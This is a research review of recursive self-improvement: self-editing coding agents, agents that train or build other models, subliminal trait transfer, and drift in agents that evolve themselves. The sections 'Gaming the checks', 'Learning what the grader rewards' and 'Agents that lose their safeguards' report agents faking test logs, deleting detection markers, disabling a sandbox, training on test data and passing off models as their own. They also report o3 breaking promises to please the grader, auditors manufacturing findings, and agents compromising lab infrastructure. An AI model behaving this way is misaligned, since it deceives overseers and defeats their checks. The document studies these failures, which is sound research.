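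The evidence on whether these changes help other models is mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, gained only 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In February 2026, OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a benchmark, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). This makes the 50% hard to interpret as a level of ability. It matters less for the comparison between versions, since they all used the same model and the starting agent also had access to any memorised solutions.

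### A faster kernel for its own models

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed the model it ran on, but AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, affected how the company trains its models. AlphaEvolve uses two Gemini models to propose programs, scores them automatically, and builds on the best ones in later rounds.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the code that does the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

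The two figures differ because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov describes the 23% as a cut in the kernel's running time. The overall saving is then

share of training time × 0.23 ≈ 0.01

which puts the kernel's share at about 4%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved only that 4%, so further gains have to come from other parts of the system. Ten successive savings of 1% would shorten training by slightly less than 10%.

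The feedback is real but weak, because a model that trains 1% faster isn't necessarily better at finding the next saving. The larger effect may be on researchers' time, since Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

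### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent got a base model with at most 4 billion weights, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single GPU. It had to find the data and write the training code itself. The four base models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

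The table compares the best agent with the base models and with the developers' own post-trained versions. The average covers all seven tests and gives more weight to those where the developers' post-training raises scores less.

| Model | Average (%) | Function calling (%) | School mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples in the prompt | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 |
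| Base, a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 |
| Official version | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 |

Much of the rise from 7.5% probably came from teaching the models to format their answers correctly, since putting a few examples in the prompt already raises the base models' score to 18.1%. The agent's models still score higher than that, but only because of function calling, where a model must write a correctly formatted call to a tool. On the other six tests together, they did slightly worse than the base models with examples.

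Agents did beat the official versions on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent trained the model only for this test, while Google had trained its version for many uses.

Scores have risen quickly since. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. The official version of Qwen3-4B scored 44.8%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base and official versions. Opus 4.6 had closed 36%, but that figure is an average over all four models, so the comparison is only rough.

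### Agents that build other agents

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and asked agents to write the program around it. Each agent had 12 or 24 hours and could test its program on practice problems. The researchers then scored the program on a hidden test. They ran 39 combinations of agent and test, three times each, and only five beat the average of the human-made baseline.

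| Builder and test | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) | Run 3 (%) | Human-made baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, terminal tasks | 39.3 | 36.0 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench | 64.0 | 65.2 | 53.6 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, competition mathematics | 76.7 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, science questions | 56.5 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, competition mathematics | 31.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 | 73.3 |

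Even five wins may overstate the builders' success. Two of them were by about one point or less, well within the variation between runs. On the mathematics, science and competitive programming tests, the baseline was a minimal program with standard prompts, not the best that engineers could build. The clearest win was Opus 4.7's on terminal tasks, where the baseline was an established agent.

Some programs scored zero because they had saved no partial answers when time ran out. The best builders tested their programs less often and used simple designs. On the reasoning tests, for example, the top programs sampled several answers and took a majority vote.

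### Gaming the checks

A self-editing agent can raise its score by interfering with the test. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that sometimes wrote a log of passing unit tests without running any. The false log stayed in the model's context, and the agent then treated its changes as tested.

Zhang and colleagues tried using the loop to reduce fake tool output. They placed special markers around the output of every real tool call, so that a marker in the model's own text would reveal a fake. Agents with fewer detected fakes scored higher, up to a maximum of 2. One line of agents reached 1.67 with changes such as removing invented tool output. Another reached 2.0 after only two edits by deleting the markers, although it had been instructed not to. Its agents still produced fakes, but the detector could not find them without the markers.

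This is decoupling, and it happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent. They found more of it when the agent could see the code. This case was easy to trace because the archive recorded every edit.

A loop can sometimes go wrong just by selecting programs that score well by accident. In STOP, one program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't enforce limits on the number of model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored better and were kept. GPT-4 also disabled a safety sandbox in 0.42% of 10,000 proposed edits, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. An explicit warning didn't reduce either rate.

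In PostTrainBench, a language model checked the agents' code for forbidden data and models. It raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, including eight in its 12 runs on the programming test. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied programming problems but left the problems otherwise unchanged. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model as its own work after its training attempts failed. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so cheating lowered the averages.

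Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. GPT-4's higher rate in STOP fits this, but the newer evidence is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second in PostTrainBench and was never flagged. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, an auditing agent flagged five of 117 runs, and at least three of those came from GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the weaker builders. According to the blog post *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, one builder wrote a program designed to crash so that its error messages would reveal the answers.

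Agents seem much more likely to cheat when a task is impossible. When Lu and colleagues withheld the key that the finished program needed to call its model, agents broke the rules in seven of eight runs. Agents almost always refused when openly asked to look for weaknesses in the test.

None of the five flagged runs in the main experiment gained anything. Lu and colleagues kept the answers in a separate container and released the password for the final test only after the builder had finished. PostTrainBench can't use this protection because its questions are public and its agents have internet access, so it has to detect cheating afterwards.

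### Do the gains continue?

A rising best score doesn't prove that a loop keeps improving. The best score in an archive can't fall, because the archive never discards a working agent, but the score can rise by luck. If 80 identical agents each had a 20% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best of them would typically score about 32%. Luck can't plausibly explain a rise to 50%, especially after tests on more tasks, but it could produce small late gains.

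In the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress slowed early when the starting agent made every edit, whereas the full method kept finding better agents for longer. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the improvement would have continued past 80 rounds, since one SWE-bench run takes about two weeks.

Some agents stop making progress partway through a single training job. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving its models after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still making progress at ten. Even when an agent succeeds in improving code, useful changes can be rare. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent that edits the training code of a small language model, kept about 20 of some 700 changes. Together, the kept changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%.

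Newer systems are designed to choose better edits or make more of the loop editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, not just its own score. This should help when the benefit of a change appears only several edits later. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, and the agents couldn't change them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. That could help a loop get past a plateau caused by a poor procedure, but it also means a bad edit can harm later edits in more ways.

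*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) changes the agent's own model instead. It generates many post-training tasks and records agents working on them, so that training on the records can build post-training skill into the model's weights. PostTrainBench, by contrast, has no feedback loop, because the small models that its agents train don't train anything themselves.

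## Do a model's goals and safeguards survive training on its own output?

A program that checks proofs or runs code can keep a model's answers correct, but it doesn't check whether the model still refuses harmful requests or what the model will do to earn a reward. Both can change while test scores hold steady or rise. How much they change seems to depend mainly on what the training rewards and whether each generation restarts from the same base model.

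### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
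2. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also found transfer through code and written reasoning. Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23–38% of the number lists, but they gave every student the same number of examples, so differences in the amount of data can't explain the results.

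Transfer usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, or at least behave very similarly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this with two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, using each as a teacher to try to give the other a preference for each of three animals. Across the six tests, the largest increase in how often a student named the teacher's preferred animal was 1.3 percentage points, and a Qwen student trained by a tiger-loving OLMo teacher named tigers less often than before. The use of numbers as training data may be part of the reason, as Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which ordinary language carried a trait between different architectures.

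Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs can't make the student worse by the loss the teacher was trained on, whatever data the step uses.

For example, suppose a trait's strength is the sum of two weights, and the teacher's training raised both by 1. Suppose the number the teacher outputs is twice the first weight minus the second, so it also rose by 1. A student that takes a gradient step towards the new output might change the first weight by +0.2 and the second by −0.1. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the trait's strength still rises by 0.1. In a different model the same weights would do other things, so imitating the numbers would not reliably strengthen the trait. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer, because it also allows the change in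 strength to be zero.

The effect is real but unreliable. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits its complexity. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, and neither transferred when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

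Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. That may be right for open models, but some of the most reliable results came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training method. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main finding but reports that the size of the effect depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that some models don't show it.

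Other experiments have found the effect in traits other than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, although students always scored below their teachers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's actual trait, so testing only for the teacher's trait might miss the change.

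The most relevant extension for self-training loops is *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which the teacher is a judge that only scores the student's answers and never shows it any text. The student still acquired the judge's trait in 17 of 48 setups. Removing the difference in reward between judges eliminated the transfer. A model that grades its successor could therefore pass on its own traits through the scores.

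### Do traits grow over generations?

Vo and colleagues repeated the number-list procedure for ten generations. They first fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls. For each later generation, they trained fresh copies of the original model on numbers generated by the previous generation. The first models mentioned owls in every test answer, their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

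These chains aren't typical, because the researchers picked two of the three starting models for producing many usable lists. Across eight models with the same owl training, the share of usable lists ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear.

A behavioural test can miss a trait that is still present in the weights. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation did not mention owls in any of 180 answers. But on every test prompt, its internal activations still differed from the original model's in the direction of the owl-trained models. Adding this difference to the original model's activations made the original model mention owls in 18.9% of answers, also without a system prompt.

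In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) followed seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and misalignment, in models trained on text that openly displayed them. When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. The trait rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs on generated documents.

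Even those increases were fragile. In a separate set of runs on chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but faded when it had trained on 26. When the trait grew, the writing also tended to be ruined, and one model ended up producing almost nothing except lucky emojis.

Growth became reliable when Roe and colleagues carried the weights forward from one round to the next and used direct preference optimization to favour the newest model's answers over the original model's. Each round then pushed the model further in the same direction. Restarting from the original model mostly stopped the growth. The setup is an extreme version of a developer updating a chatbot on user feedback, since it assumes that people always prefer the newest model.

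When a model receives no outside reward, chance can largely determine how it drifts. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a model with 2 billion weights rate its own answers from 0 to 9, without criteria, and used the ratings as rewards. Sixty runs began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order. In some, the model ended up claiming human-like feelings. In one it expressed political loyalty, and in another it praised its own answer as a perfect exam essay. Zhong calls this a toy project, and many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost anything, so their claims about feelings mean little.

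### Agents that lose their safeguards

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety in agents that update their model, memory, tools or workflow. The table shows how two kinds of change affected responses to requests for harmful code:

| What the agent updated | Measure | Before (%) | After (%) | After a simple fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
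| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The memory held strategies a coding agent had distilled from three rounds of ordinary software problems. The fix was an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently.

In the workflow experiment, an automatic search for better coding performance arrived at a harmless-looking design that makes three attempts and selects one. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the selection step always prefers an answer to a refusal, all three refuse only

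0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%, so the agent could lose most of its refusals without any change to the model. Reminding the selection step about safety helped only a little.

An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past ratings favoured an action that was wrong for the new customer or patient. Leading models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memory. Since the cases were designed to elicit the shortcut, the figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. In a simulated customer service run of 100 rounds, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then deteriorated suddenly after an unjustified refund had earned a high rating.

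Safety gradually declined as self-training changed the weights of every model that Shao and colleagues tested, including Absolute Zero models, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Later safety training raised one 7-billion-weight model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. These comparisons don't show whether ordinary training on the same kinds of task would have done as much harm.

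Unlike the other evidence, the evidence on tools includes no measurements from before the agents began updating themselves. Agents built a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it in a riskier one. Averaged over eight models, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. When Shao and colleagues offered agents public software with hidden malicious code, the best model rejected it 7.3% of the time, or 69.0% when told to check for safety. These results show that agents often use tools unsafely, but they don't establish that self-updating made the agents less safe.

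### Learning what the grader rewards

Coding agents that fake test results are clearly pursuing the score. It is harder to tell what a well-behaved model is pursuing, because serving the user and pleasing the grader look identical whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader:

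1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

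Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

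| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

For most of their other tests, they report the gap in log-odds,

log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))

where p and q are the rates in the two columns. On this scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late model had already broken its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it trained on any documents. Its dishonesty therefore wasn't a product of the documents, but it largely stopped when the model learned that the grader valued honesty.

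The same trend appeared with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little when those other authorities conflicted with each other, so they weren't simply more responsive to documents in general. The increase was less clear on two of the four main tests. The results come from a single training run and don't show how o3 behaved after safety training.

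Why would training strengthen a trait that nobody rewarded? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)

where z is the strength of the trait in an answer, and w is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. If an update makes those answers 10% more probable and the rest 10% less, the share rises from 50% to 55%. The reward need not mention the trait, as long as the two are correlated.

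Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring such training pressures. Variety may be one source of pressure, since *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

To see why, suppose training consists of 100 updates, each of which makes a successful strategy 10% stronger. With one environment, a specialised habit and a general strategy both get all 100 updates, so a general strategy that starts 1,000 times weaker stays 1,000 times weaker. With ten environments, each specialised habit gets only ten updates and grows 2.6-fold, while the general strategy still gets all 100, grows about 13,800-fold and overtakes them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

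But the argument applies to any strategy that works everywhere, which includes doing what the user asked as well as reward-seeking. Variety alone doesn't favour one over the other. Reward-seeking has the advantage where the grader rewards something the user didn't want, so varied training is more worrying when the graders are flawed.

### Can a loop produce a safer successor?

A model can also generate training data that makes its successor safer. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model used a written principle to criticise its own answers to harmful requests, then rewrote them, and could repeat these steps several times. Researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions, without human labels of which answers were harmful.

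People provided the external signal by writing the 16 principles and supplying example critiques and revisions for the model to follow. Further revisions sometimes improved the answers, but less obviously. The procedure produces one successor, so its success is weak evidence about a chain in which each generation criticises answers for the next. Such a chain could let faults through, as any filter with a blind spot does, because a model can't correct a fault it doesn't recognise.

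Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction) in realistic situations. According to Samyani and Jozdien's summary in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), the model improved broadly on several alignment tests. In their replication, 100 steps of similar training improved GPT-OSS-20B in areas it hadn't trained on and made it more resistant to prompts that assign it a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their generated data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

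Højmark and colleagues raise a more basic problem with this kind of training. It might teach a reward-seeking model only that the grader currently rewards honesty, and the model would then pass the same tests as an honest one.

Models can also help by checking other models, but a checker can learn to game the rewards used to train it. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models for unwanted behaviour. When they rewarded alarming findings, the auditor learned to manufacture them. When they rewarded it for identifying a behaviour planted in the other model's instructions, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

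Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model was harder to game. Rosu and Wang also used models with no planted behaviour for half of the training, which kept false alarms rare. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. It also worked on models whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning. A trait like the one in Vo and colleagues' tenth generation would be a harder test, since an auditor that used the wrong system prompt might never detect it.

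## How closely does AI-driven AI development resemble these systems?

Leading AI laboratories now run many of these loops at once. AI writes most of the code, runs experiments, produces training data and grades outputs, and the resulting model takes on more of the same work. People still choose the goals and decide what to release. This process gets more outside correction than most of the experiments did. Each generation can also have a new architecture, more data and more chips, whereas the experiments usually held these fixed.

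### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

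Three other measures come closer to research:

| Measure (Anthropic) | Earlier | Spring 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of a small training program | about 3× | about 52× | Goal and checks fixed in advance |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% | 76% | Claude judges success |
| Better next step than the researcher's | 51% | 64% | Only moments when the researcher went off course |

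A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up on the first task, but Anthropic warns that the result is weak evidence about the speed of real training runs. The last row leaves out another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong. At those moments, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time overall.

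Claude-based agents have also completed a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

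OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. By mid-August, the company's research agents were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every human workday. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

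The company's November figures vary by task, even within engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

An outside test had less favourable results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. Adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none.

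Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still couldn't match its results, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. The test covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

### What corrects each part of the loop

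Each part of the process gets a different external signal:

| Part of the loop | External signal | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Tests, human review, failures in use | Bugs that no test covers |
| Running experiments | Loss on held-out real data, benchmarks | Lucky runs and leaked questions |
| Making training data | Verifiers, human examples, results of training on the data | Rare cases that a filter removes |
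| Grading outputs | Human ratings, known answers | Errors that the grader and the model share |
| Choosing directions | Human judgement and, later, results and users | Better questions that nobody asked |

Code gets the fastest and clearest correction, as it did for self-editing agents. Even so, Anthropic's existing tests and reviewers missed bugs that later caused incidents on its website, and the company estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them. Claude now reviews proposed changes before they merge. This is a useful check, but Claude also writes most of the code, so the reviewer may share some of the author's blind spots.

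Loss on real text is harder for a model to influence, as long as the text stays out of training. This loss works well for comparing two training recipes, but it can't show whether the finished model will be honest or useful. Users can judge usefulness, although their feedback arrives late and they may reward flattery.

Grading is the part that most resembles the self-rewarding loops. Two of Anthropic's three measures above rely on Claude to judge Claude, although in the next-step test the judge could see how the session had turned out and the competing model could not.

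### Do the gains follow the strength of the signal?

The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks improvement signals by reliability. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, followed by the results of running code, learned judges, and a model's assessment of itself. They find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking, though they call it a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law".

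In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. One outside check in the third round was enough to make it rise again.

Most of the evidence from language models fits the ranking. For example, models usually kept improving for longer with answers from Python than with majority votes. But a strong verifier screens out only the problems it checks for. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, Lean rejected false proofs but accepted useless theorems. The ranking may also partly reflect the subject matter, because the best verifiers exist in mathematics and programming, where goals are clear and practice takes few resources.

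The ranking suggests that laboratories will automate coding and optimisation before the choice of research directions. Chen and colleagues divide that choice into two tasks. The first, judging proposed directions, can be partly tested. One benchmark compared models' assessments of 1,099 research proposals with human reviewers' scores, and all twelve leading models were too optimistic. The second task is to come up with directions and notice when a question is no longer worth asking. No signal in the ranking covers this task, because each one measures progress towards a goal that somebody has already set.

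Chen and colleagues' closest example of a closed development loop is A-Evolve-Training. It ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention, choosing data, launching training runs and deciding which changes to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

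Partway through, the system's internal score kept reaching new highs while the external one stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a very high internal score as a reason to reject a candidate. This is encouraging, because most of the loops in earlier experiments kept optimising a misleading score until someone stopped them. But the system needed the external score to discover the problem, and people had set its objective.

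### Stability is a separate question from speed

A loop can be stable, meaning it keeps its errors under control, without improving quickly, and fast improvement doesn't make it stable. AlphaEvolve cut training time by 1% with no apparent harm, but this sped up development very little. Majority voting improved some models quickly and then ruined them.

Speeding up AI development can make it less stable if people do part of the error correction. In the one-line error model, suppose each generation would pass on 1.2 times the previous generation's error without human review. If people check half of all changes and remove every inherited error they find, the factor falls to 0.6 and old errors die out. If AI then produces eight times as many changes and people can check no more than before, they check only one change in sixteen. The factor rises to about 1.13, and errors grow from one generation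 to the next.

Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Requiring changes to wait for a human reviewer slows development but keeps the protection that review provides. Having Claude review the changes instead restores the speed, but it preserves stability only if Claude catches the problems people would have caught.

People at AI laboratories can also stop the loop and rebuild it, a safeguard that the experiments mostly lacked. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. The safeguard worked after the agents had done something visible, but it would be less useful against a slow change in a model's goals. Anthropic warns that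 today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors.

There is little direct evidence on that risk. Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in little more than a year, so the loop in its present form has run for only a few generations. Many of the failures in small experiments took more generations than that to appear.

### When would progress speed up?

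Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI did all AI research. Better software would then mean better researchers, who would improve the software further, even without more chips. Working against this, ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. A simple growth model shows how the two effects compete:

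growth rate of S = k · S^a · S^(−b) = k · S^(a − b)

S is the level of software, meaning how much AI systems can achieve with a given amount of computing. The exponent a measures how strongly better software speeds up research, b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant. Progress accelerates only if a is larger than b.

Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.4. Each doubling of S multiplies the contribution of research by 1.41, but it also makes further progress 1.32 times as hard. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7%, and the next doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the two exponents trade places, each doubling takes about 7% more time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

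| | Growth varies as S^(+0.1) | Growth varies as S^(−0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Twenty-first doubling | 3 months | 48 months |
| First 5 doublings together | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
| First 10 together | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| First 20 together | 11.2 years | 41.8 years |

Software keeps improving in both cases, so slowing growth doesn't mean collapse or even a plateau. The early doublings also look fairly similar, so it is hard to tell which case applies from a few years of data. In the accelerating case, the model produces infinitely many doublings in just under 15 years, which can't happen in reality. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore add an upper limit on software efficiency, as well as diminishing returns when many researchers work in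 parallel.

Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence on past research that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. That evidence comes from research led by people, and a workforce of AI agents might have different strengths and weaknesses. For instance, many copies of one model could all pursue the same bad idea.

The main objection is that research also needs computing power. If thinking and coding take half of a project's time and running experiments takes the rest, infinitely fast AI researchers would only double the pace. In the growth model, scarce computing power lowers a, because extra researchers accomplish less when they can't test their ideas. With b at 0.4, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.3 turns the accelerating case into the slowing one.

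Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. The same chips can then test more ideas, and a training run that now takes months could get shorter. This reply is weaker if researchers can learn how to improve the largest models only from full-scale experiments, because those experiments would grow along with the models.

Whitfill and Wu used data from four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024 to test whether research labour can substitute for computing power. According to Chen and colleagues, it could in one model, which would allow acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. The other model accounted for the growing size of the largest training runs. In that model, research needs both labour and computing power, so a shortage of computing power would hold it back. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending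 on what counts as a useful experiment.

### What each position can take from the experiments

A few small examples support those who expect acceleration. Progress sped up among the optimizers that trained one another in 2021, and self-modification added to the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's report, as saying that each version of Claude could in future build the next "without human involvement". In the report, Anthropic considers it more likely for now that gains will compound while people continue to set directions.

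The examples are limited because VeLO couldn't train a copy of its own design, and the self-editing agents started from a deliberately simple program. Laboratories can get past some of the plateaus seen in these experiments by changing the architecture or the tasks. But they lack the quick comparisons that guided the 2021 optimizers, because nobody can measure within hours whether a new model is a better researcher.

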